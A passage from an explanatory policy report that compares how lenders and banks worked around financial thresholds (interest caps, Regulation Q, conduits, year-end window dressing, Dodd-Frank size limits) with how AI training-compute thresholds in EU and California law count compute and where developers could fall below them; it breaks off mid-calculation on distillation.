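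M-Shwari also responded to the competition. It raised the credit limits of its safest quarter of customers by about 117 shillings on average (a little over a dollar), while the limits of its riskiest quarter fell by about 42 shillings (about 40 cents). The average limit was only about 840 shillings. Riskier customers also began to save more with M-Shwari, since savings helped them qualify for larger loans and keep access to its credit, even though that credit cost several times as much as the capped loans.

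Narayanan and colleagues built a model with two lenders, M-Shwari and a typical rival, to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. Each lender chooses how risky a borrower to accept and how much to lend. The results are in the model's own units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Borrower welfare | Before the cap | Cap with M-Shwari exempt | Cap on both lenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
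| All borrowers | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Low credit scores | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| High credit scores | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

With the exemption, riskier borrowers could still borrow but no longer had a choice of lender. Without it, neither lender would have lent to them, and safer borrowers would have been better off because both lenders' loans would have been cheap. The three outcomes for the average borrower ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the model's least certain parameter.

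The zero comes from the model's assumption that M-Shwari, if held to its rival's rate of about 1.2 percent a month, would have refused the same people its rival refused. M-Shwari was much larger and might have served some of them more cheaply. But the lower rate would have cut its income from each loan by about five-sixths, so it would surely have turned many people away. The study also covers only the first weeks of the cap, so it cannot show whether borrowers or lenders adapted later.

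### American bank partnerships and the true lender

In the United States, some lenders get round interest-rate caps by working with a bank. The states set most caps on consumer loans, and a non-bank lender must normally obey the cap in the borrower's state. But federal law lets a bank charge customers anywhere in the country the rate allowed in its home state, and some states, such as Utah, have no general cap.

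In a typical partnership, the non-bank finds the customer, takes the application through its website and decides whom to accept using rules the bank has approved. The bank signs the contract and pays out the money. A few days later it sells the loan, or most of the right to the repayments, to the non-bank, which collects the payments and keeps most of the profit. A borrower in a state with a 36 percent cap can end up paying 100 percent or more.

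Suppose a bank lends $1,000 at a rate above the state's cap and sells 95 percent of the loan to a non-bank three days later. Whether the loan is lawful can depend on which company is the "true lender". If the test is whose name is on the contract, the bank is the lender and the cap doesn't apply. Many courts instead look at which company has the "predominant economic interest", meaning most of the risk and profit. Under that test the non-bank is the lender, and the loan has been over the legal limit from the start.

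West Virginia's highest court took the economic view in 2014, when it upheld a judgment against CashCall, a Californian company that bought loans from a South Dakota bank within days of the bank making them. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, took the opposite view. Its rule treated a national bank as the lender if the contract named it as such or if it funded the loan on the day it was made. Congress cancelled the rule in June 2021 under a law that bars the regulator from issuing a substantially similar one unless new legislation authorises it.

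That leaves the test to courts and state legislatures, so the result can differ between states. Illinois wrote the economic test into its lending law in 2021, along with a 36 percent cap that includes fees. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller (2023), which found that credit in Illinois then shifted towards borrowers with good credit records. This would be consistent with what happened in both Chile and Kenya. Riskier borrowers pay more than the legal maximum when a partnership escapes the cap, but some of them can't borrow if the state blocks the partnership.

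### When a cap can help borrowers

A cap can help the borrowers it is meant to protect. It lowers prices without reducing credit if it falls between the lender's cost and the price the lender was charging. The lender in the invented example had no profit to give up, but suppose it has no local competitors and charges $180 for the $500 loan that costs it $125. A cap of 30 percent limits the charge to $150. The lender still makes $25, so it keeps lending, and the borrower saves $30. With a cap of 20 percent, the lender could charge only $100, so it would refuse the loan.

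An interest-rate cap can even increase lending. A lender without competitors may serve fewer people than it profitably could, because attracting more of them would mean lowering its price for everyone. Once a cap has lowered the price, the lender has less reason to limit its lending. After Bangladesh capped interest rates on loans to large companies, banks lent more and did not cut off riskier companies, according to research by Kuroishi, LaPoint and Miyauchi (2025) that Narayanan and colleagues cite.

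Galenianos and Gavazza, in *Regulatory Interventions in Consumer Financial Markets*, study American credit cards. Cardholders receive many offers but examine few of them, so issuers can charge high rates without losing much business. In a model fitted to data on this market, interest-rate caps reduced credit only modestly, took away much of the issuers' market power and left consumers far better off. The result is simulated, but the model explains how a market with many lenders can still have little competition on price. There is also some evidence from actual loans in Peru, where Burga and colleagues found that, in local markets dominated by a few banks, the banks most exposed to the cap replaced risky borrowers with safe and new firms, with a net positive effect on credit.

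Chile should be a good test of this argument, because its banks had plenty of market power. Cuesta and Sepúlveda estimated that the banks charged 29 percent more than their costs, and that market power accounted for about nine-tenths of the gap. Borrowers still lost overall under the cap. A single cap applies both to rates that are high because the bank has little competition and to rates that are high because the borrower is expensive to serve, so it cut profits on some loans and made others unprofitable. In their model, a cap that rose with the borrower's risk reduced the average loss by about 27 percent.

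Cuesta and Sepúlveda also simulated mergers among the nine largest banks, one at a time, until only one bank was left. In the February 2021 version of their paper, the cap did less harm as competition weakened, but borrowers lost even under a monopoly. In the revision seven months later, the same cap would increase welfare in a less competitive market. Market power could therefore still justify a cap in principle, though Chile's actual market did not meet the conditions. Because the result reversed between versions, legislators also can't use it to determine how weak competition must be for a cap to help.

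Another argument for caps is that some people are better off without the loan. This is most plausible for payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive, and which many borrowers renew repeatedly. Cuesta and Sepúlveda cite several studies in which access to such loans worsened financial distress. But Jonathan Zinman (2010), cited by Narayanan and colleagues, found that households that lost access to payday loans after Oregon capped them did worse in the short run.

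The argument is weaker in Chile, where the average loan ran for almost three years at about 23 percent a year. Defaults there fell by 18 percent after the reform, so some of the people whom banks turned away would probably have failed to repay, and a few may have been better off without a loan. But a survey of 1,003 Chilean loan applicants suggests that most refusals did not benefit the people refused. Among households that had gone through hardship, those that used bank credit to cope were 36 percentage points less likely to have unpaid bills than those that relied on other means. However, banks prefer to lend to people who can pay their bills, so the loans may not explain all of the difference.

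### Who paid, and how far the comparison goes

In the best-measured cases, the burden of a cap fell mainly on borrowers who were expensive to serve because they were risky or wanted small sums. They either lost access to credit or paid for it through fees, shop prices or exempt lenders. Safer borrowers gained a little in Kenya, and in Chile they lost much less than riskier ones. Lenders gave up some profit, and Kenya's small banks, which depended on risky business customers, were hit harder than the large ones. Where lenders had been charging well above their costs, borrowers could gain, but only if the cap still let lenders cover the cost of lending to them.

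This pattern does not carry over directly to compute thresholds, because most of them trigger duties rather than limit prices. A lender can't lawfully charge interest above the cap to make a loan profitable, but a developer that crosses a compute threshold may still charge whatever its customers will pay. The sums are also very different. Kenya's cap cut what M-Shwari's rivals earned on a phone loan by more than 80 percent, whereas the hypothetical duties in the previous section cost about 3 percent as much as the training run. Few AI customers are likely to lose a service because its developer had to publish a safety framework.

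An interest-rate cap also affects the smallest loans most, because the fixed cost of lending is largest relative to their size, whereas a compute threshold does not apply to the smallest models.

Interest-rate caps also differ from most of the AI laws described so far in whom they protect. A borrower who pays an illegal rate is a party to the deal and may prefer it to having no loan, which makes the harm from circumvention hard to judge. Most of the AI laws aim to protect the public from serious accidents and misuse. Someone injured in such an accident may never have used the model, and gets nothing in return if its developer avoids the rule.

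Interest-rate caps are a better guide to rules that can block a transaction, such as a licence requirement for exporting chips. A refused licence, like a refused loan, leaves the customer to go without, pay more elsewhere or find a supplier outside the rule. The comparison also holds for how a rule defines what it covers, whatever it does to those above the threshold. M-Shwari's rivals had to cut their prices by more than four-fifths because they used a different name from M-Shwari's for the same kind of charge.

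## What happened at other financial thresholds?

Besides caps on loan interest, banks face numerical limits on what they pay savers, how much of their own money they must hold against losses, and how large they can grow before stricter supervision begins. Banks sometimes complied with the wording of a limit while carrying on much as before. In other cases, the business moved to companies outside the regulator's authority, so rewording the limit could not bring it back.

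### Regulation Q: a ceiling on savers' interest

The US Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. It also required the Federal Reserve to set a ceiling on interest rates for savings accounts and fixed-term deposits, which it did in Regulation Q. Supporters of the ceiling blamed the bank failures of the Depression partly on banks that had paid too much interest on deposits in the 1920s and then made risky investments to cover the expense.

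The ceiling on the interest banks could pay savers hardly mattered for three decades. In 1936, according to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), Treasury bills (short-term loans to the government) paid less than 0.25 percent, while banks could pay up to 2.5 percent. By 1966, Treasury bills paid nearly 5 percent. The Federal Reserve often raised the ceiling, but market rates kept overtaking it. The limit had become severe mainly because the economy had changed.

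Banks were banned from paying interest on demand deposits, so they competed for deposits in ways that didn't count as interest. They handled customers' cheques below cost and gave away toasters and umbrellas. Savings banks got round the ban by inventing an account that paid interest but let customers make payments with something very like a cheque.

Other money left American banks. Companies and wealthy people could open Eurodollar accounts, which are dollar deposits at banks outside the United States, where the ceiling did not apply. In the 1970s money-market funds gave ordinary households a similar option. These funds pool customers' money, lend it for short periods at market rates and pass on the interest. Customers could write cheques on their holdings, and the funds kept each share at $1, so a holding felt like a bank account. Because it legally wasn't one, the fund could pay whatever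 it earned.

Congress had already tried widening the rule once. In late 1965 the Federal Reserve raised the ceiling for banks, and large banks drew so much money away from savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, that mortgage credit became scarce in 1966. In response, Congress put the savings associations under a ceiling too, slightly higher than the one for banks, to keep money flowing into housing. The money-market funds then grew outside the wider rule.

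Pyle (1974), in *The Losses on Savings Deposits from Interest Rate Regulation*, modelled the interest savings institutions would have paid without the ceilings that Congress imposed in 1966. He estimated that savers lost more than $5 billion in interest between 1968 and 1970, or about $25 for every person in the country. That figure leaves out the value of the free services.

It also doesn't divide the loss between large and small savers. Small savers may have lost the most, since they had fewer other places to put their money. Regulators generally set looser limits on large deposits because they assumed large depositors could easily move their money elsewhere. In 1970 the Treasury also raised the minimum Treasury bill purchase from $1,000 to $10,000, which shut out most households until money-market funds became common. Businesses and home buyers who depended on small banks and savings associations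 suffered too, because those lenders ran short of money whenever market rates jumped.

By the 1970s large banks wanted the ceilings gone. Small banks and savings associations mostly wanted to keep them, as did builders and estate agents, who feared that mortgages would become scarcer. According to Federal Reserve History, the treatment of small savers broke the deadlock, after groups representing consumers and retired people joined the campaign for repeal. In 1980 Congress passed a law to phase out the ceilings on savings and fixed-term deposits by 1986. Two years later it sped this up by creating a type of account on which banks could pay market rates immediately. The ban on paying interest on demand deposits lasted until 2011.

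### Conduits: keeping the risk without the capital

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the international rules in force before 2008, a bank needed at least $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary company loans, so a bank with $1 billion of such loans needed $80 million.

If another company held the loans and the bank guaranteed that company's debts, the bank's capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee. A credit guarantee, which covered the risk that the loans would go bad, required the same $80 million. A liquidity guarantee was only supposed to cover a temporary shortage of cash. In the United States, it required no capital until 2004 and a tenth of the normal amount, or $8 million, afterwards.

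Banks responded by setting up conduits, separate companies that bought loans and securities typically lasting three to five years. A conduit paid for these by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and sold new paper to pay off the old. If it couldn't sell new paper, the bank behind it had to pay investors in full.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks made liquidity guarantees function as credit guarantees. Formally, the bank had to pay only if the conduit's assets were not in default. But the contracts defined default using measures that changed slowly, such as a credit rating falling below a certain grade or late payments rising past a set level. Investors who heard bad news could decline to buy new paper and collect from the bank within weeks, long before the assets met the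 contracts' definition of default.

American banks also had to pass a simpler test, which compared capital with total assets. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts in similar vehicles. The body that sets American accounting standards then told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, which would have brought the assets into the simpler test. A bank was exempt if someone else bore the conduit's expected loss, the average loss that past default rates predicted. Since past defaults had been rare, this came to only about 0.1 percent of conduit assets. Banks sold that small share of the risk to outsiders and kept the risk of a large loss. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper between them, and less than $1 billion stayed on its balance sheet.

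The amount of asset-backed commercial paper closely tracked the capital rules. It was flat from late 2001 to late 2004, while the capital treatment of conduits was uncertain. Regulators then confirmed the low capital requirement, and by July 2007 the total had reached $1.3 trillion, twice its level at the start of 2004. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required full capital for conduit assets, banks sponsored no conduits.

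Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks. Those with less equity relative to their assets did more conduit business backed by liquidity guarantees. The researchers found no such link for credit guarantees, which carried almost the same risk but saved no capital. Saving capital is therefore a likelier motive than wanting riskier investments, which should have led weaker banks to use more credit guarantees too.

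On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities. Investors feared anything similar and stopped renewing conduit paper. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December.

The investors lost very little. Only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and everyone with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. The banks lost an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, a range based on the assumption that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. Citigroup's conduits were about as large as its $91 billion of core capital, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro were more than twice as large as its core capital.

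The public's share is much harder to isolate, because governments rescued whole banks rather than their conduits alone. The German state-owned bank KfW lost billions of euros on its rescue of IKB, a small lender that sponsored one of the ten largest conduits. The US Treasury put $45 billion into Citigroup and later sold its holding at a profit. That profit didn't compensate people who lost jobs or homes in the recession, of which conduits were only one cause.

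American regulators withdrew the special treatment in 2010, so a bank that had to put a conduit on its balance sheet also had to hold capital for it. International rules agreed that year added a minimum ratio of capital to a bank's total exposure, including its guarantees. Regulators already supervised the banks that had made the guarantees, so they could count them at something closer to their real risk without needing authority over the conduits, which looked like a separate industry.

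### Shrinking for 31 December

After the crisis, regulators made the banks whose failure would do the most damage hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, designed a scoring system to identify them. A bank earns points for its size, its links to other financial companies, its activity across borders and other signs of importance. For each item:

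points = bank's amount ÷ worldwide total × weight × 10,000

Derivatives traded directly between companies, for instance, have a weight of one-fifteenth in the score. A bank with 6 percent of the worldwide total gets 0.06 × 1/15 × 10,000, or 40 points. A bank that scores a total of 130 points faces a surcharge of 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). The surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 230 points and again at 330.

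Banks report most of these amounts as of year-end. Suppose the bank in this example has 232 points in total. If it cuts its derivatives by a tenth before 31 December, its score falls to 228. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it then needs $5 billion less capital. It can rebuild the position in January. This practice, known as window dressing, is lawful, unlike splitting a cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is a crime.

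The Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks. These banks also calculate a second score, which can raise their surcharge but not lower it. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the system, reports that these second scores tend to cluster just below the level that would trigger a higher surcharge, especially at year-end. (Regulation Q is now the name of the Federal Reserve's capital rules, which are unrelated to the old ceiling on savers' interest.) The proposal also cites research that found that American banks subject to the surcharge cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did.

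Some of that shrinkage would happen anyway, since trading slows in late December. Basel Committee research attributes about half of the year-end contraction it observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence was not robust. The exact share is open to argument, but a seasonal slowdown alone would not make scores cluster just below a step, and it should affect banks with and without a surcharge alike.

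Window dressing shifts part of the burden to banks that don't do it. A bank's points depend on its share of the worldwide total, so one bank's temporary cut raises every other bank's score, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024). In the example, the cut would raise the score of a rival of the same size from 40 points to about 40.2. That increase is tiny, but many banks may be cutting at once, and a rival close to a step could end up with a higher surcharge. Companies that borrow in short-term money markets can also find cash scarce when large banks pull back together. Everyone else gets a banking system with less capital than the rules intended, and the shortfall lasts a whole year because the year-end score sets the surcharge for that long.

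The Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end amounts with averages over the year, preferably of daily figures. With about 250 business days in a year, a one-day cut of 10 percent would lower a daily average by only 0.04 percent. A bank would have to stay smaller for most of the year to reduce its score by much, and then the lower score would be accurate. The Committee also warned that if only some items were averaged, banks could shift their window dressing to the others. It had proposed to start in 2027 but was still working on the plan in late 2024, according to Markets Media's *Basel Committee reaffirms expectation to implement Basel III in full*.

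The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in March 2026. Banks that pay the surcharge would report daily averages for the items they can most easily change for a day, such as derivatives and securities held for trading, and monthly averages for items that are harder to measure. Officials also want smaller steps in the second score, so that a bank just below a step has less to gain from staying there. ISDA, SIFMA and IIF (2026) asked for derivatives to be averaged monthly too. They argued that banks cancel offsetting contracts in periodic rounds, and that daily figures would count the temporary build-up between rounds. That may be true, but a bank that knew which days counted could time the rounds to lower its reported figures. As of 1 December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the surcharge rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge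 Framework* (2026).

### American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, set stricter rules for banks with larger total assets. At $10 billion, a bank had to run its own yearly stress tests and came under the supervision of a new consumer protection agency. It also lost income from the fee that shops pay a customer's bank on each debit card purchase. For banks above this threshold, the Federal Reserve's 2011 rule cut that fee from an average of 44 cents to about 24 cents on a $40 purchase. At $50 billion, banks had to meet further standards on capital, ready cash and planning for their own failure.

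The debit-card rule creates a large notch, because a bank that crosses $10 billion in assets loses income on every debit purchase. A hypothetical bank with $9.9 billion of assets and 100 million debit purchases a year would lose about $20 million a year in fees by growing to $10.1 billion. If its assets earn 1 percent after expenses, the extra $200 million would bring in only $2 million a year. The bank would need about $12 billion of assets to make up the loss. Few banks can grow by a fifth in a year through ordinary lending, so the sensible choices are to stay just below $10 billion or to buy another bank and end up well above it.

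New York Community Bancorp tried both staying just below the $50 billion threshold and moving well past it in one step. For several years it sold loans it had made in order to stay below, and it ended both 2016 and 2017 with about $49 billion of assets. In 2015 it had agreed to buy Astoria Financial, which had about $15 billion of assets, but the deal fell through. After Congress raised the threshold in May 2018, the company grew to about $52 billion by the end of that year. One bank's history can't establish how common these strategies were.

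The two thresholds also measured size differently. Under the debit-card rule, the fee depends on a bank's assets on 31 December, so banks just over $10 billion have the same reason to shrink for a day as the largest banks. The $50 billion standards used a four-quarter average, so New York Community Bancorp had to keep its assets down all year. Averaging prevents a bank from getting under a threshold by shrinking for a day, but the bank still has a reason to stay below it.

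Who bore the cost depended on the threshold. When a bank stays under $10 billion in assets to keep its debit-card income, shops keep paying the higher fee, and their customers probably pay some of it through prices. New York Community Bancorp stayed under $50 billion partly by selling loans it had made, so its shareholders probably bore most of the cost by giving up the profit on those loans.

In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards from $100 billion where it saw a need. Congress also stopped requiring stress tests for banks just above $10 billion, but left the debit-card threshold unchanged. The American economy had grown by a little over a third since 2010, before adjusting for inflation, so a threshold that kept pace would have been about $70 billion. Most of the increase was therefore a decision to relax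 the rules for mid-sized banks.

The Federal Reserve then sorted large banks into four classes, based only partly on size. For example, a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets falls into a stricter class if it has at least $75 billion in the kind of short-term funding that lenders can withdraw in a panic.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022 and was in the most lightly regulated of the four classes when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the earlier rules, which had a lower threshold, would have held the bank to stricter standards on capital and ready cash. The review also identified failures by the bank's managers and by supervisors who were slow to act, so it is uncertain whether the earlier rules would have saved the bank. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion by the first official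 estimate. The authorities charged other banks to recover much of that money, so those banks paid for a risk that the higher threshold had allowed a competitor to take.

Bank thresholds may soon change again, as *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Banks want the thresholds to rise with economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). EconoTimes reports that officials are considering adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds in rules that the Federal Reserve alone controls every five years. This would stop inflation from gradually pushing smaller banks over a threshold, but banks close to one would still face the same jump in requirements if they crossed it.

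### Better wording or wider reach

When a bank keeps the same business and changes only how that business is counted under the rule, the regulator can usually fix the problem by changing what it measures. Banks avoided rules in this way by using liquidity guarantees and by shrinking at year-end. The regulator already had authority over the banks and could demand the figures. The obstacles were mostly political, because the banks that gained from the old measure argued for keeping it.

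Tightening a rule can drive customers away faster once they have a good substitute that the rule doesn't cover. For this reason, rewording Regulation Q could not have saved it. If the Federal Reserve had counted gifts such as toasters as interest, banks would have had even less to offer savers, and more money would have gone to money-market funds. Congress could have extended the interest ceiling to those funds, as it had to savings associations, but it had no such power over banks in London.

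A bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion in assets needs neither remedy, because it really is small and legislators meant to exempt small banks. If legislators don't want banks to limit their growth to stay under the threshold, they can phase in the duties so that crossing it costs less.

AI regulators will likewise have to identify how developers are avoiding a threshold. If a developer splits or relabels a training run to stay under it, regulators can change what counts towards the total. If the developer moves the run abroad, a better definition of compute won't help unless the law also covers the finished model. The EU's law covers any model that a company puts on the EU market, wherever it was trained, but it doesn't apply to a developer that also gives up that market.

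## What does a training-compute threshold count, and what does it leave out?

The compute total compared with a legal threshold depends on which stages of a model's development the law counts. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, more specialised datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Some training data is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer can also build on an older model's parameters instead of starting from scratch, or have the finished model do extra computation during use, such as reasoning at length before answering.

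### What the two laws count

California's statute counts the compute used for the original training run and for any subsequent "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or computation at the time of use. New York's amended act follows this definition closely.

The EU's wording is broader. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers anything meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.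 The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
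| Training the teacher used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training older models whose parameters go into the new one | Counted | Counted if the developer materially modifies an earlier model |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Extra computation at the time of use | Not counted | Not counted |

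Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other data on the internet. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

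The Commission's rule is stricter in places than its advisers proposed. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledged that recital 111 names it. They also suggested counting less compute for a model assembled from several older ones. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10^25. The Commission counts all ten, for a total of 10^26. This leaves developers less room to hide computation. But combining models adds much less ability than one would expect from the total, and Erben and colleagues warned that full counting could discourage a useful technique.

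The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent, but nothing about counting compute. The threshold in Article 51 remained 10^25. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, which leaves some doubt about whether the Commission reissued them. The version the firm describes has the same 10^23 threshold as the July 2025 version.

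Even where the rule is clear, the total is imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Some tolerance is hard to avoid. Erben and colleagues compared the two standard methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's size and data, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 estimates.

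### One model under two counting rules

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and then 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

- If the law counts only pre-training, the total is 8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26.
- If the law counts both stages, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it.

California counts both pre-training and later training, so this is a frontier model there. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether later training counted, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. The model exceeds the EU's threshold either way, because its pre-training compute alone is eight times that threshold.

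The figure for reinforcement learning can also vary greatly, depending on whether it includes the computation used to generate the attempts that the model is trained on. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took only about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have left out more than 99 percent of the computation.

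That is an extreme case, and language models don't search in the same way. But they also have to generate many answers during reinforcement learning, and the EU guidelines count the compute used to generate them as long as the answers stay private. California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably includes this compute too, though the statute is unclear.

### When another company modifies the model

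Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

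The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a company could have changed a small model extensively without reaching it, while someone making the same changes to a large model would have crossed it.

A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model and crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold now and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

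The one-third threshold may be too high. According to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its R1 model's total compute after pre-training, and this made the model much better at reasoning. If another company had done that work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have used about a quarter of the original compute (20 ÷ 80) and stayed below the threshold. But the threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still treat such a company as the provider if the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

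California, by contrast, counts only the compute that a developer has itself used or intends to use, so a company that makes modest changes to someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer. This spares small companies, but when several companies each carry out part of the training, it could also leave all of them below the threshold.

### How large the gaps could be

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training compute four techniques could save and proposed changes to the law. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was in force, before California's statute and the Commission's guidelines existed. Later rules have closed some of the gaps they found.

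| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | General ability improves measurably above about 15% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover the student whenever the teacher is over the line |
| Model expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Lower the threshold to match the saving |
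| Extra computation at the time of use | 100 to 1,000 times more computation per use replaces about 100 times the training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15 percent figure comes from a published scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos took an improvement of 2 percent in the model's prediction error as the smallest they could reliably tell from noise. In that scaling law, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so the increase in compute needed is:

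0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15. The reinforcement learning in the earlier example used 37.5 percent as much compute as the pre-training, so it would count under this rule.

One proposal avoided counting all fine-tuning because small adjustments are so common. At the time, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. The EU and California have since gone further by counting all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

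The scaling law describes general pre-training, but a small amount of fine-tuning can have a much larger effect on a particular skill. In research that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model with about 2 percent of its original training compute raised its score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledged similar exceptions. A percentage threshold can therefore identify substantial retraining, but it will miss some changes that matter for safety.

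The tenfold saving from model reuse is less certain, because the results behind it measure different things. One language model, TinyBERT, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily need proportionally less training. Another figure, 9.6, is the reduction in the number of steps software agents needed to learn their tasks when they had teachers. In the most direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another distilled model reportedly used 50 times less. Ten is a reasonable round number for a large saving, but it would often be wrong if a law applied it to every distilled model.

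Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version. The estimated compute savings of 20 to 76 percent come mostly from experiments on small language models such as BERT and GPT-2, though the highest figure is for an image model. These percentages may not hold near 10^26 FLOP. The EU guidelines require a developer to count compute from both the original training and the expansion, but they don't adjust the total for the saving. A model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could still reach the same ability with a total below 10^25 FLOP.

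Computation at the time of use is a harder problem because it isn't part of training. When a developer divides compute efficiently between a model's size and its training data, both grow together. Training compute then rises with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute used per token of output rises only in proportion to that number. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. Raising this a thousandfold to 10^14, for example by making many attempts at each question and keeping the best, would give results like those of a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP.

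They doubted that many developers would cut training compute in this way to avoid a threshold, because every use of the model would then take more computation. By their figures, the extra computation would exceed the amount saved in training after about a trillion tokens of output. A popular chatbot would reach that total quickly, but someone who needed a few thousand answers to difficult questions would not, so the extra computation does little to prevent a small number of dangerous uses.

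How much training compute can be replaced by extra computation during use depends on the task. For mathematics and programming, an estimated 100,000 to a million times more computation per use can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. For most other abilities, the benefit levels off much sooner. The supporting experiments used problems where a computer can check which of many attempts is right, and few real tasks are so easy to check.

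Pistillo and Villalobos caution that none of the experiments they used was designed to measure compute savings. Later work supports the direction of their argument more than the exact figures. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110 don't cover computation at the time of use, and gives the same hundredfold trade as an illustration, not a new measurement. Erben and colleagues point out that any such fix is limited, because every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to favour techniques it doesn't count, and new techniques can appear within a year.

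### An unreleased teacher and its student

The treatment of distillation matters most when a company trains a very large model, keeps it for internal use and sells a smaller model that learned from it. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has a trillion parameters. It writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and the company uses them to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Training the student takes:

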